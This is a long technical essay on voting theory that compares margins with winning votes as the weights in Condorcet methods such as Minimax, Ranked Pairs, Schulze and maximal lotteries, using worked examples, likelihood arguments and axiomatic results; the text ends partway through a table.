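Two players each name a candidate without knowing the other's choice. If one names x and the other names y, the first player receives M(x,y) and the second receives M(y,x). The game is zero-sum because M(y,x) = −M(x,y), and symmetric because both players have the same options and payoffs. If there is a Condorcet winner, naming that candidate is the best strategy. In a cycle, any fixed choice loses to some other choice, so a player does better to choose at random.

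A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every candidate is at least zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery exists. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C in the standard example. The lottery has to meet three conditions:

- Against A: 10c − 20b ≥ 0, so c ≥ 2b.
- Against B: 20a − 25c ≥ 0, so a ≥ 1.25c.
- Against C: 25b − 10a ≥ 0, so 2.5b ≥ a.

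Putting them together gives a ≥ 1.25c ≥ 2.5b ≥ a. The chain begins and ends with a, so all of its terms must be equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

a = 25/55, b = 10/55 and c = 20/55,

or about 45%, 18% and 36%. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A has the best chance because B beats C by 25, the largest margin in the election.

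If the same game uses winning votes instead, the player who names the winner of a contest gains the winner's votes in that contest, and the other player loses as many. The probabilities become 40/155 for A, 55/155 for B and 60/155 for C, or about 26%, 35% and 39%. C is now the most likely winner and A the least likely.

Margins and winning votes can give different probabilities even when every ballot is complete, because the probabilities depend on the sizes of the weights. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, margins give A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, while winning votes give them about 38%, 32% and 30%. The probabilities are closer together with winning votes because the three majorities, 42, 35 and 33, are much closer in proportion than their margins of 24, 10 and 6.

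Other changes that preserve the order of the weights also affect the result. Brandl and Brandt consider a variant that cubes every margin. In the standard example, cubing raises A's chance from 45% to 63% but doesn't change the results of Ranked Pairs, Schulze or Minimax. Germain Kreweras's 1965 version of the rule uses only the directions of the arrows, so it gives each candidate in a three-way cycle a one-third chance. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that linear programming, a standard optimization technique, can find maximal lotteries efficiently.

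Some papers define the game with vote shares. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) sets the payoff for naming x against y to the share of voters who prefer x to y, which makes the value of the game one-half. With complete ballots, this share is one-half plus M(x,y)/2n, where n is the number of voters, so the game produces the same lotteries as margins. With truncated ballots, the two shares in a contest can add up to less than 1. In the standard example, B receives 0.40 against C, and C receives 0.15 against B. Splitting ties brings the total back to 1 and restores the lottery based on margins.

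### Where the choice of weight matters

*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) lists Copeland, Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle among the rules that need only margins. This is true of their usual definitions, but all except Copeland change if winning votes replace the margins.

| Rule | What it uses | Can the weight change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Who wins each contest | No |
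| Minimax | Each candidate's strongest defeat | Yes, if ballots contain ties or are truncated |
| Ranked Pairs | The order of the defeats by strength | Yes, if ballots contain ties or are truncated |
| Schulze | The weakest link in each path | Yes, if ballots contain ties or are truncated |
| Split Cycle | The weakest defeat in each cycle | Yes, if ballots contain ties or are truncated |
| Kemeny | The total weight behind each ranking | Not between raw counts and margins; winning votes can change it even with complete ballots |
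| Borda | The sum of each candidate's weights | Yes, between raw counts and margins, if ballots contain ties or are truncated |
| Maximal lotteries | The size of every weight | Yes, between margins and winning votes, even with complete ballots |

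## What information each weight keeps and what it is worth as evidence

Each weight reduces a contest's two vote counts to one number, which loses information. The margin doesn't show how many voters expressed a preference, and winning votes don't show how many opposed the winner. How much either loss matters depends on what information the voting rule needs and what its weights are supposed to measure.

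### Classes of rules

Ding and colleagues refine Fishburn's classes C1 and C2 for ballots that contain ties. Each class in the following table includes all the classes below it.

| Class | What the rule needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head | Every pairwise count and the number of voters | Strict Pareto |
| C2 | Every pairwise count | Weak Pareto, Minimax with winning votes |
| Margin-based | The margins | Kemeny, maximal lotteries |
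| Ordinal margins | The order of the margins | Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle, all with margins |
| C1 | Who wins each contest | Copeland |

Plurality voting falls outside the table because it needs first preferences, which the pairwise counts don't record. For example, an election with the two ballots A>B>C and C>B>A has a 1–1 tie in every pair, and so does one with the ballots B>A>C and C>A>B. But the first preferences go to A and C in the first election and to B and C in the second.

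The two Pareto rules show how the upper classes differ. The weak version excludes y if some voter prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. The raw counts show whether this condition holds, but margins don't, since a margin of 2 could come from a 2–0 or a 4–2 count. Winning votes don't either, since 4–0 and 4–2 both have a weight of 4. The strict version excludes y only if every voter prefers x to y, so it also requires the number of voters, because a 4–0 count is unanimous among four voters but not among ten.

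With complete ballots, the margin and the number of voters determine both counts for a pair, so a margin of 20 among 100 voters means 60–40. With truncated ballots, a margin of 25 among 100 voters could mean 25–0, 40–15 or 62–37. In the winning-votes graph, a weight of 40 could likewise mean anything from 40–0 to 40–39. Adding the pair turnouts to either graph restores both counts.

Ding and colleagues also consider counts that give a full vote to both tied candidates. These leave the margins unchanged but can't distinguish a tie from a pair of opposing votes. If one voter prefers a to b and another ties them, the count is 2–1. The count is also 2–1 if two voters prefer a and one prefers b, although only in the second election does anyone prefer b to a.

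### Building an election from its margins

McGarvey's method for producing any pattern of arrows also works for margins, as Debord showed in 1987. To give A a margin of 2 over B in a four-candidate election, add these two ballots:

- A > B > C > D
- D > C > A > B

The two ballots cancel on every pair of candidates except A and B. In general, the first ballot ranks x, then y, then everyone else, and the second ranks everyone else in reverse order, then x, then y. Producing a margin of 40 takes 20 such pairs of ballots.

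Complete ballots can't reproduce the standard example's mix of even and odd margins (20, 25 and 10), but doubling them to 40, 50 and 20 solves the problem. The construction then needs 55 pairs of ballots, which add up to this election:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 45 | A > B > C |
| 35 | B > C > A |
| 30 | C > A > B |

In another election, A beats B by 75 to 35, B beats C by 80 to 30, and C beats A by 65 to 45. Every margin-based rule discussed so far gives the same result when all the margins double, so each gives the same result here as in the standard example. Minimax with margins elects A in both. Minimax with winning votes elects C in the standard example but A here, where C's victory over A is the weakest by either weight.

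*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) states that complete ballots can produce a set of margins exactly when the margins are all even or all odd. If any pair is tied, its margin is zero, so all the margins must be even. To produce odd margins, we can start with any one ballot, whose margins are each 1 or −1. Subtracting these from the target margins leaves even numbers, which pairs of ballots can produce. Adding the first ballot to those pairs then gives the target margins.

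Truncated ballots remove the restriction. If the second voter in the example above ranks D > C and stops, the two ballots add only 1 to A's margin over B, from the first ballot, and still cancel on every other pair. Repeating this step for different pairs can produce any set of whole-number margins.

Rules that use only the order of the margins allow a further simplification. *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* (2025) assigns a margin of 0 to tied pairs, 2 to the weakest victories, 4 to the next weakest, and so on, then uses Debord's theorem to obtain the ballots. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) similarly doubles its weights to make them even. Doubling doesn't change the outcome because the rule it studies, which is related to Split Cycle but more elaborate, depends only on the order of the weights.

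Complete ballots can therefore produce any order of victories, including the order that winning votes give in the standard example. With four voters for A>B>C, three for B>C>A and five for C>A>B, A beats B by 9 to 3, C beats A by 8 to 4, and B beats C by 7 to 5. C wins this election under either weight. For a rule that only compares victories, choosing a weight means deciding whether the standard example is more like this 12-voter election or the 110-voter one.

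### The margin as a measure of evidence

Condorcet treated votes as evidence about which candidate is really better. Suppose either x or y is the better candidate, and each voter who states a preference between them is right with the same probability p, greater than one-half, independently of the others. Let a voters prefer x and b voters prefer y.

- If x is better, the probability of these votes is proportional to pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ.
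- If y is better, it is proportional to pᵇ(1 − p)ᵃ.

Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the votes favor the hypothesis that x is better:

(p/(1 − p))ᵃ⁻ᵇ.

The exponent is the margin. Taking logarithms gives

log-likelihood ratio = M(x,y) × log(p/(1 − p)).

Since log(p/(1 − p)) is a positive constant, a larger margin is always stronger evidence. Each pair of opposing votes cancels exactly, so the number of such pairs does not affect the strength of the evidence.

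If voters are right 60% of the time, a 55–45 vote is about 58 times more likely when the winner is the better candidate than when the loser is, as Young (1994) calculates in *Optimal Group Decisions*. In the standard example, this is the ratio for C's 55–45 victory over A. The ratio is about 3,300 for A's 60–40 victory over B and 25,000 for B's 40–15 victory over C. Assuming a different voter accuracy above 50% would change these ratios but not their order.

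Winning votes are a poor guide to this kind of evidence. A victory with 40 winning votes has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if the count is 40–39 and about 11 million if it is 40–0.

In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, List (2004) derives the same formula for juries and includes the prior probability of guilt, meaning how likely guilt seemed before the vote. Suppose this is one in a thousand, jurors are right 60% of the time, and conviction requires 99% certainty. A lead of 29 votes is enough for a jury of any size. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, while 315 votes out of 600 would suffice. No fixed percentage has the same effect, so List concludes that a special majority should be defined as a required lead rather than a required share if the aim is to reach the correct verdict.

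The argument extends to complete rankings if voters' judgments of different pairs are also independent. Young finds that the most likely ranking is then the one Kemeny's rule selects. In the standard example, that is A>B>C, which matches 10 more preferences than the runner-up, B>C>A. With p at 0.6, A>B>C is therefore about 58 times as likely as B>C>A. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, A has a 98% chance of being the best candidate. Even with p at 0.51, A is still the most likely to be the best, at 42%, ahead of B at 34% and C at 24%.

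Not every rule that uses margins is a good way to weigh evidence. If two separate groups of voters each provide their best evidence for A, the combined evidence should favor A too. This condition is called consistency. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) reports that Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2005 that a rule that violates it can't be a maximum likelihood estimator.

Minimax violates it. The method elects A from the 110 complete ballots above, and also from a second group of 48 voters, 26 ranking A>C>B and 22 ranking C>B>A, where A beats both rivals. When the groups are combined, A beats B by 101 to 57, C beats A by 87 to 71, and B beats C by only 80 to 78, so Minimax elects C. Winning votes give the same results because all the ballots are complete. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method also elect the same candidates. The likelihood argument supports using margins to measure the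 evidence in a single contest, but it doesn't support overriding the weakest defeat as the best way to combine several contests.

### Comparing 10–0 with 510–490

Margins rank a 510–490 victory above a 10–0 victory, since 20 is larger than 10. Many people would have more confidence in the unanimous result, and a standard statistical test supports that judgment.

The test asks how surprising the result would be if every voter had flipped a coin. The average margin would be zero, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the pair turnout. Dividing the actual margin by that number gives the test statistic:

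M(x,y)/√t(x,y).

Dividing the margin by the square root of the number of votes gives 10/√10, or about 3.16, for 10–0 and 20/√1,000, or about 0.63, for 510–490. If each voter chose by flipping a fair coin, x would win all 10 votes with probability 1 in 1,024, but would lead by at least 20 among 1,000 voters about 27% of the time.

The test checks whether the votes could be due to chance alone, whereas the likelihood ratio compares how probable the votes are if one candidate or the other is better, assuming that voters are right, for example, 60% of the time. Under that assumption, 1,000 voters should split about 600–400. A 510–490 result would be extraordinarily unlikely whichever candidate was better, although it would still be about 3,300 times more likely if the winner was better than if the loser was. That result would be good reason to doubt that voters are right 60% of the time.

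Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, use the vote to learn how reliable the jurors are as well as whether the defendant is guilty. Before the vote, they treat every probability of a correct vote between one-half and 1 as equally likely, and they let jurors be better at recognizing guilt than innocence or the reverse. A 10–0 vote for guilt then makes guilt 99.95% probable. A 56–44 vote makes it only 88.39% probable, even though the margin is 12 instead of 10. A close vote suggests that the question is hard, which makes each vote weaker evidence.

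In their jury model, the same margin is weaker evidence when more people vote. If the margin stays fixed while the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right falls toward one-half. The probability approaches one if the margin grows faster than the square root of the number of voters.

The table below applies the measures to the standard example and to the 10–0 and 510–490 victories. The last column uses Romeijn and Atkinson's formula.

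| Count | Winning votes | Margin | Likelihood ratio if p = 0.6 | Test statistic | Chance that the winner is better if p is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–15 | 40 | 25 | 25,251 | 3.37 | 99.97% |
| 60–40 | 60 | 20 | 3,325 | 2.00 | 97.7% |
| 55–45 | 55 | 10 | 58 | 1.00 | 84.0% |
| 10–0 | 10 | 10 | 58 | 3.16 | 99.95% |
| 510–490 | 510 | 20 | 3,325 | 0.63 | 73.6% |

If voters are equally good at judging every pair, one value of p applies throughout the election and margins give the right order. If some pairs are harder to judge than others and nobody knows which, turnout matters too. This doesn't favor winning votes, because for a given margin, higher turnout increases the winning votes but makes the victory weaker evidence in Romeijn and Atkinson's model.

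In the standard example, all the measures except winning votes rank B's 40–15 victory over C as the strongest and C's 55–45 victory over A as the weakest. Minimax would elect A with any of these other measures.

### How well the assumptions hold

Voters aren't all equally well informed. If their abilities were known, each voter i should get a weight of log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the probability that the voter is right. In Young's example of a central bank, a member who is right 90% of the time should have about 5.4 times as many votes as one who is right 60% of the time.

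A guesser's vote has zero weight as evidence. Secret ballots hide who guessed, but guessers' votes tend to cancel in the margins. If 30 voters guess and split 15–15, the margin stays the same, while the winning side's raw vote count rises by 15.

Voters may also judge some pairs more accurately than others, which could reverse the order of the victories by strength of evidence. Suppose voters are right 60% of the time about A and C. B's 40–15 victory over C would be weaker evidence than C's 55–45 victory over A only if they were right about B and C less than about 54% of the time. But at that accuracy, 55 voters would have less than a 1% chance of producing a split as lopsided as 40–15.

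List finds another exception when voters recognize one candidate's superiority more reliably than the other's. Suppose they choose x 60% of the time when x is better, and y 70% of the time when y is better. Two opposing votes no longer cancel, because together they are more likely if x is better. A 10–10 tie would favor x by almost 4 to 1. At a given margin, higher turnout therefore favors x whether x wins or loses, whereas using winning votes as the weight favors whichever candidate wins. A rule that treats all candidates alike can't correct for this difference in reliability.

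The assumption that voters judge independently is harder to defend. Parties, newspapers and friends influence many people at once, so 40 matching ballots may represent far fewer than 40 separate judgments. Romeijn and Atkinson likewise note that a small jury may be unanimous because of groupthink.

Dependence between voters can change the result. Suppose each of the three groups in the standard example follows one adviser, so there are three independent judgments instead of 100. A beats B by 2 to 1, C beats A by 2 to 1, and B and C tie at 1 to 1 because the first group's adviser expresses no preference between them. C is the only undefeated candidate. Winning votes also elect C, but they don't correct for dependence in general, because a bloc of 60 followers still counts as 60 votes.

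The extension to complete rankings also assumes that a voter's opinion on one pair is independent of that voter's opinions on other pairs, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) lists as a separate assumption. Such voters could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no ranked ballot can express. With three candidates and p at 0.6, 24% of them would have cyclic preferences. The calculation also treats a ballot that ranks only A as two independent judgments, A over B and A over C, though the voter may have made only one, that A is the best.

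A more basic assumption is that one candidate really is better for everyone. Young gives examples where people share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it, such as central bankers deciding whether to raise interest rates. Voters in a political election may want different things, and then none of these probabilities has a clear meaning.

### What leaving a pair unranked may indicate

The likelihood calculation ignores voters who express no preference between x and y. This is correct if voters are equally likely to express no preference whichever candidate is better. Suppose each voter prefers the better candidate with probability u, prefers the worse one with probability v, and otherwise expresses no preference. Each voter who expresses no preference then multiplies both likelihoods by 1 − u − v. This factor cancels in the likelihood ratio, leaving (u/v)ᵃ⁻ᵇ.

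If the silent voters are uninformed, they should have a weight of zero, and their silence may make the remaining votes more reliable. In the standard example, suppose the 45 voters who rank only A know nothing about B and C, while the 55 who compare them have studied both and are right 70% of the time instead of 60%. The likelihood ratio for B's victory over C rises from about 25,000 to more than a billion. Requiring everyone to rank B and C would add 45 guesses but no information about which is better.

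Silence could also mean that a voter rejects both candidates, and Woodall bases one of his criteria on this reading. It would then be evidence that B and C are both bad, but it wouldn't show which is worse, so their margin would still be the right measure of the evidence for one over the other. A rule that used the rejections would need a separate measure of how acceptable each candidate is, because neither margins nor winning votes distinguish a voter who rejects both candidates from one who likes both equally.

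A more general model can treat a missing comparison as evidence about the whole ranking. In *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders*, Xia and Conitzer allow voters' preferences to be incomplete and assign a probability to each possible comparison and to the absence of one. The resulting maximum likelihood rules, which they call pairwise scoring rules, include generalizations of Kemeny and Borda.

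In such a model, one might assume that voters are more likely to leave two candidates unranked when the candidates are close in quality. The 45 voters who don't compare B and C would then be evidence that B and C are next to each other in the correct ranking. This would count against C>A>B, which Ranked Pairs produces with winning votes, because it separates B and C, but not against A>B>C, which Ranked Pairs produces with margins. A different assumption about why voters leave candidates unranked could favor a different ranking, and the ballots alone don't show which assumption is right.

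## Principles that amount to using margins

The statistical argument for margins applies only if voters are trying to answer the same question. If they want different things, it is better to start from what treating them equally requires. Ding and colleagues state several principles of equal treatment without referring to margins, and prove that a voting rule satisfies all of them exactly when it is margin-based. Their results hold whether the rule produces a winner, a ranking or a lottery. Anyone who prefers winning votes must therefore reject at least one of the principles, specifically one about ties.

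### Complete ballots

Preferential Equality applies when two voters both rank x immediately above y. If one of them swaps x and y, the result must be the same whichever voter does so.

Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first preferences, violates this principle. In an example from Ding and colleagues, 37% of voters rank D>M>R, 3% rank D>R>M, 32% rank R>M>D and 28% rank M>R>D. M is eliminated first, and R beats D by 60 to 40. If the 3% who rank D>R>M move M above R, R still wins. If the same number of R>M>D voters make that move, R falls to 29% of first preferences and M rises to 31%, so R is eliminated and M wins. Ding and colleagues found unequal influence of this kind in at least 17% of 194 American ranked-choice elections without a first-round majority, after reducing each to its top three candidates.

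Every rule that uses only pairwise counts, including rules based on margins or winning votes, satisfies Preferential Equality, because either voter's switch moves one vote from x's side to y's.

Under Neutral Reversal, a principle from the mathematician Donald Saari, adding two complete ballots with opposite rankings, such as A>B>C and C>B>A, must not change the result of an election. The idea is that two voters who disagree about every pair of candidates balance each other out.

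When all ballots are complete, the rules that satisfy both principles are exactly the margin-based ones. Every margin-based rule satisfies them because an opposed pair adds nothing to any margin, and the margins change in the same way whichever voter switches. To prove the converse, we have to show that any election can be turned into any other with the same margins, using only steps that the two principles allow.

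With three candidates, cancelling opposed ballots is enough. Take Condorcet's second election, with its 60 voters. The eight C>B>A ballots cancel eight of the 23 A>B>C ballots, and the two B>A>C ballots cancel two of the ten C>A>B ballots. That leaves 40 ballots:

- 15 for A>B>C
- 17 for B>C>A
- 8 for C>A>B

The margins determine these numbers. For example, 15 is half the sum of A's margin over B (6) and B's margin over C (24). Any other set of complete ballots with the same three margins reduces to the same 40 ballots, so Neutral Reversal requires the same result.

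Four candidates have 24 possible rankings, which form 12 opposed pairs, but only six margins. Cancelling is no longer enough. Consider these two-voter elections:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First election | C>A>B>D | B>A>C>D |
| Second election | C>B>A>D | A>B>C>D |

Both elections have the same margins, and neither has opposed ballots to cancel. They differ only in which voter prefers A to B. In a third election, with ballots C>A>B>D and A>B>C>D, both voters prefer A to B. If voter 2 switches A and B, we get the first election, and if voter 1 switches them, we get the second. Preferential Equality therefore requires the first two elections to have the same result.

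The general proof combines the two kinds of step:

1. Take two ballots. The aim is to turn the first into the reverse of the second by swapping neighboring candidates, one pair at a time.
2. To change x>y into y>x on the first ballot, add two opposed ballots. One ranks y, then x, then everyone else. The other ranks everyone else in reverse order, then x, then y.
3. Make the swap on the first ballot, and make the opposite swap on the added ballot that starts with y. Both added ballots now rank x immediately above y and disagree about every other pair.
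4. Once the two original ballots are opposed, remove them and go on to the next two.

In the end, only added ballots remain, in pairs that each give some x a margin of 2 over some y. Pairs that favor x over y cancel pairs that favor y over x. This leaves M(x,y)/2 pairs for each victory of x over y, as in McGarvey's and Debord's constructions. Two elections with the same margins therefore end up with the same ballots. If the number of voters is odd, the proof sets aside one ballot that both elections share.

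Minimax satisfies both principles with either weight when ballots are complete. An opposed pair of ballots adds one winning vote to every victory, which leaves the order of the victories unchanged. But opposed pairs can change the result of a rule that uses the sizes of winning votes as well as their order. In Condorcet's second election, adding 100 opposed pairs changes the probabilities of A, B and C in the lottery based on winning votes from about 38%, 32% and 30% to about 35%, 33% and 32%, while the lottery based on margins stays the same.

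### Ballots with ties

For ballots with ties, Ding and colleagues use three more principles:

- Homogeneity: copying every ballot the same number of times does not change the result.
- Tiebreaking Compensation: if two voters tie the same group of candidates and then break the tie in exactly opposite orders, the result does not change.
- Neutral Indifference: adding a blank ballot does not change the result.

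If voters may tie candidates anywhere on the ballot, a rule that satisfies Homogeneity is margin-based exactly when it also satisfies the other two.

The standard example shows how the proof works. Copy every ballot once, which makes 200. There are now 90 ballots that rank only A. Let half of those voters rank B second and the other half rank C second:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 45 | A > B > C |
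| 45 | A > C > B |
| 80 | B > C > A |
| 30 | C > A > B |

Homogeneity permits copying the ballots, and Tiebreaking Compensation permits completing the rankings. After both steps, every ballot is complete and every margin has doubled. A beats B by 120 to 80, B beats C by 125 to 75, and C beats A by 110 to 90. Minimax now elects A with either weight, so a version of Minimax that satisfies both principles must also elect A in the standard example. Minimax with winning votes elects C there and satisfies Homogeneity, so it must violate Tiebreaking Compensation.

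The completed ballots give the same comparison as tie splitting, but the counterexample still works if only 32 of the original 45 A voters break their tie between B and C. They do so in pairs, with one voter ranking B over C and the other C over B, so the margins don't change. After 15 pairs, B's victory over C has 55 winning votes, the same as C's victory over A, and A and C tie under Minimax. After the sixteenth pair, A is the sole winner.

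Many public elections allow voters to leave candidates unranked but not to tie the ones they rank. In that case the theorem also requires Preferential Equality, which Tiebreaking Compensation implies when ties are allowed anywhere. Two voters with opposite preferences between neighboring candidates x and y could first have tied them, then broken the tie either way. This argument fails if ties are allowed only in last place, because a voter who ranks x and y above z can't tie x and y.

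Homogeneity is also necessary. One artificial rule uses Minimax with margins when the number of nonblank ballots is even and Copeland when it is odd. It satisfies all the other principles, and it elects A in the standard example. Adding three ballots, one listing only A, one only B and one only C, doesn't change the margins, but the total is now 103, which is odd, and the result is a three-way tie. The rule violates homogeneity because copying all 103 ballots once would make the total even and A the winner again.

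*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* cites the theorem to justify considering only margin-based rules, but it lists Preferential Equality, Tiebreaking Compensation and Neutral Reversal without Homogeneity. The artificial rule is a counterexample to that version. The theorem holds if Homogeneity is added, because one can then copy the ballots, complete them and apply the theorem for complete ballots.

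Ding and colleagues also give a version for head-to-head rules, which use only the pairwise counts and the number of voters. Such a rule is margin-based exactly when it satisfies Neutral Indifference and Nonlinear Neutral Reversal. Nonlinear Neutral Reversal extends Neutral Reversal to opposed ballots with ties, such as B>A=C and A=C>B.

Two elections with the same margins can be given identical head-to-head vote counts by adding ballots. If one election has d more votes for x over y than the other, it also has d more for y over x. The election with fewer votes between x and y gets d ballots that rank x first, y second, and everyone else tied below them, along with d reversed copies. The other election gets d ballots that tie x and y above everyone else, along with d reversed copies. Both additions have the same effect on every other pair, but only the first adds votes between x and y, which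 closes the gap. Repeating this for every pair makes all the head-to-head counts equal, and adding blank ballots then makes the number of voters equal.

Winning votes fail this version too. Adding 16 pairs of B>A=C and A=C>B ballots to the standard example has the same effect on the winner as letting 32 voters break their ties:

| Change | A against B | B against C | C against A | Minimax, margins | Minimax, winning votes |
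|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60–40 | 40–15 | 55–45 | A | C |
| 32 A voters break their tie | 60–40 | 56–31 | 55–45 | A | A |
| Add 16 opposed pairs | 76–56 | 56–31 | 55–45 | A | A |

Each opposed pair adds one vote to each side of both of B's contests and none to the contest between C and A. B's victory over C gains 16 winning votes and overtakes C's victory over A.

### Positive involvement

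Another argument for margins uses positive involvement, the principle that if a rule elects x and one more voter arrives who ranks x alone in first place, x should still win. This argument does not rely on ballots cancelling.

Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, give a short proof that Minimax with margins satisfies positive involvement. A new ballot with x alone in first place reduces every rival's margin over x by one, so x's score, the largest of those margins, also falls by one. A single ballot can't change any margin by more than one, so no other score falls by more than one, and if x had the lowest score before, it still does.

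With winning votes, C wins the standard example. If 21 more voters turn out and rank C>B>A, B beats A by 61 to 60 and still beats C by 40 to 36, so B is the Condorcet winner and wins the election. By turning out, the new voters have replaced their favorite with their second choice. With margins, A would have won without them, so they replace their last choice with their second.

The proof for margins fails for winning votes because a defeat's weight jumps at a tie. The new ballots turn A's narrow victory over B into a defeat, so the weight of B's worst defeat falls from 60 to zero, while C's only defeat keeps its weight of 40. The problem affects a limited range of turnout in this example. B wins if between 20 and 24 of these voters arrive, B and C tie if 25 arrive, and C beats everyone if more arrive.

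Woodall's raw-count rule, which elects the candidate whose lowest count against any rival is highest, satisfies positive involvement. A new ballot that ranks x first raises x's lowest count by one and no other candidate's by more than one. But the rule can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Winning votes avoid this by discarding the losing side's count, and discarding it causes the jump.

Minimax shares this failure with every Condorcet method that elects C in the standard example, since any such method must elect B once the 21 voters arrive. These methods include Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle with winning votes. A Condorcet method that elects B in the standard example fails too. If 11 voters who rank B>A>C join, A beats B by 60 to 51 and C by 56 to 55, so B loses after gaining 11 first preferences.

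A is therefore the only possible winner for a Condorcet method that satisfies positive involvement. Adding voters who rank A first could not make B or C the Condorcet winner, because B already loses to A, and C would need at least 26 such voters to overtake B, while ten would be enough to end C's lead over A. This argument gives the same winner as margins without assuming that margins are the right measure or that opposed ballots cancel out.

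It does not settle every cycle. In Condorcet's second election, the same test rules out C, since seven more C>B>A ballots would make B the Condorcet winner, but it allows either A or B. Holliday and Pacuit therefore add further conditions:

- The rule treats voters alike and candidates alike.
- Copying every ballot once never makes a winner lose.
- Adding one ballot for each possible complete ranking never makes a winner lose.
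- If a voter moves a winner from last place alone to first place alone, that candidate becomes the only winner.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that, with three candidates, a Condorcet method that satisfies these conditions and positive involvement must choose from the winners of Minimax with margins. The theorem covers truncated ballots. Minimax with winning votes satisfies every condition except positive involvement. They show this failure with a smaller example and take it as an argument for margins.

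With four or more candidates, the argument is weaker. Minimax and Split Cycle with margins still satisfy positive involvement, but Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Kemeny can violate it even with margins. Anyone who uses Schulze therefore accepts some violations, although margins avoid the ones that winning votes cause with three candidates. Holliday and Pacuit also cite a theorem that, with four candidates, no Condorcet method can satisfy positive involvement and never elect a candidate who loses to every other candidate, if the method depends only on the order of the margins and picks a single winner whenever all the margins differ. Minimax can elect such a candidate.

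### Do opposed ballots really balance?

Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, accepts that Neutral Reversal captures an important part of neutrality but mentions a possible objection. If one voter ranks A>B>C and another ranks C>B>A, neither puts B last. Together, their ballots may be a reason to elect B as a compromise, and cancelling them discards that reason.

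To act on this objection, a rule would also have to violate Preferential Equality. If two voters with the ballots A>B>C and C>B>A exchange their preferences between A and B, their ballots become B>A>C and C>A>B. These ballots are also opposed, but A is now in the middle instead of B. Preferential Equality requires the result to stay the same, so opposed ballots can't give special help to the middle candidate.

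A weaker assumption, which Ding and colleagues call Block Invariance, can also replace Neutral Reversal. It says that adding one ballot for each possible ranking changes nothing, which is hard to object to because such a set treats every candidate identically. With three candidates, the set has six ballots, which form three opposed pairs, each with a different candidate in the middle. By Preferential Equality, any three opposed pairs have the same effect as this set, so they also change nothing. Tripling an election with one added pair gives the tripled original election with three added pairs, so by Homogeneity a single pair changes nothing either. Ding and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for any number of candidates.

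So a supporter of compromise candidates has to argue that positions on the ballot matter, and in some cases they might. Suppose we knew that every voter considered their first choice far better than their second, but their second only slightly better than their third. Switching the top two candidates would then matter more than switching the bottom two. Positions might also matter if voters chose carefully at the top of the ballot and ranked the rest at random. Ding and colleagues accept both exceptions, but defend Preferential Equality for elections where nobody has such systematic information about preference gaps or random rankings, which seems to describe most public elections.

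Neither objection is a reason to prefer winning votes, because Minimax with winning votes also satisfies Preferential Equality and Neutral Reversal. Someone who thinks first preferences deserve extra weight should want a rule that counts first preferences. The appeal to compromise also doesn't justify the failure in the standard example, because the ballots added there, B>A=C and A=C>B, have no candidate in the middle.

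The objection about ties does distinguish margins from raw vote counts. Two voters who tie B and C may mean that they would accept either. Replacing them with one voter for B>C and one for C>B turns agreement into conflict, but their margin is still zero. Tiebreaking Compensation treats the two situations as equivalent, and a critic could reasonably disagree.

But winning votes respond oddly when voters replace a tie with a preference. In the standard example, if 16 A voters add B>C and nobody adds C>B, B beats C by 56 to 15 and the winner changes from C to A. If another 16 then add C>B, the count becomes 56 to 31 and A still wins, even though the second group is as large as the first and has the opposite preference. If a tie is a meaningful statement, withdrawing it in favor of C should presumably matter, as withdrawing it in favor of B does.

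Reading a blank as a rejection does not clearly favor C either. The 45 voters who listed only A would reject C, while 40 others explicitly put A last.

A blank could also mean that the voter has made no comparison at all, even between the candidates on the ballot and those left off. Ding and colleagues prove versions of their theorems for this reading, so it is not a defense of winning votes. It does change the counts, because a ballot that lists only A would be equivalent to a blank one. In the standard example, B would then beat both A and C by 40 to 15 and win with either weight.

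The remaining disagreement is about what a pairwise contest should measure. Risse argues that no rule for cancelling ballots is neutral about the purpose of an election. Saari would also cancel sets such as A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, because each candidate appears once in every position. Suppose three voters rank B>A>C and two rank A>B>C, so B beats A by 3 to 2. Adding two copies of that set makes A the Condorcet winner, beating B by 6 to 5. If the aim is to compare candidates by their average position, as the Borda count does, the added ballots are irrelevant and B should still win. But they contain four preferences for A over B and only two for B over A, so there is no reason to ignore them if the aim is to respect majorities.

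Tiebreaking Compensation is also compelling if the strength of B's victory over C is the balance of preferences between them, because adding one vote to each side does not change that balance. If strength is instead the number of people whose preference the result would override, the first 16 voters make B's majority larger and the next 16 do not make it smaller.

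## The case for counting the size of the majority

The simplest argument for winning votes, apart from any effect on insincere ballots, is that a rule should override as few people as possible. Schulze begins from a similar idea. He writes that a good method "minimizes the number of 'overruled' voters (according to some heuristic)", and says this is why Minimax was popular for so long.

If each overridden voter has the same complaint, C is the best choice in the standard example, since electing C overrides only the 40 voters who prefer B to C.

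### Who counts as overruled

Schulze's phrase "according to some heuristic" doesn't specify how to count the people who lose out. There are several ways to do it, and they don't all favor C.

| What to count | If A wins | If B wins | If C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest majority overridden | 55 | 60 | **40** |
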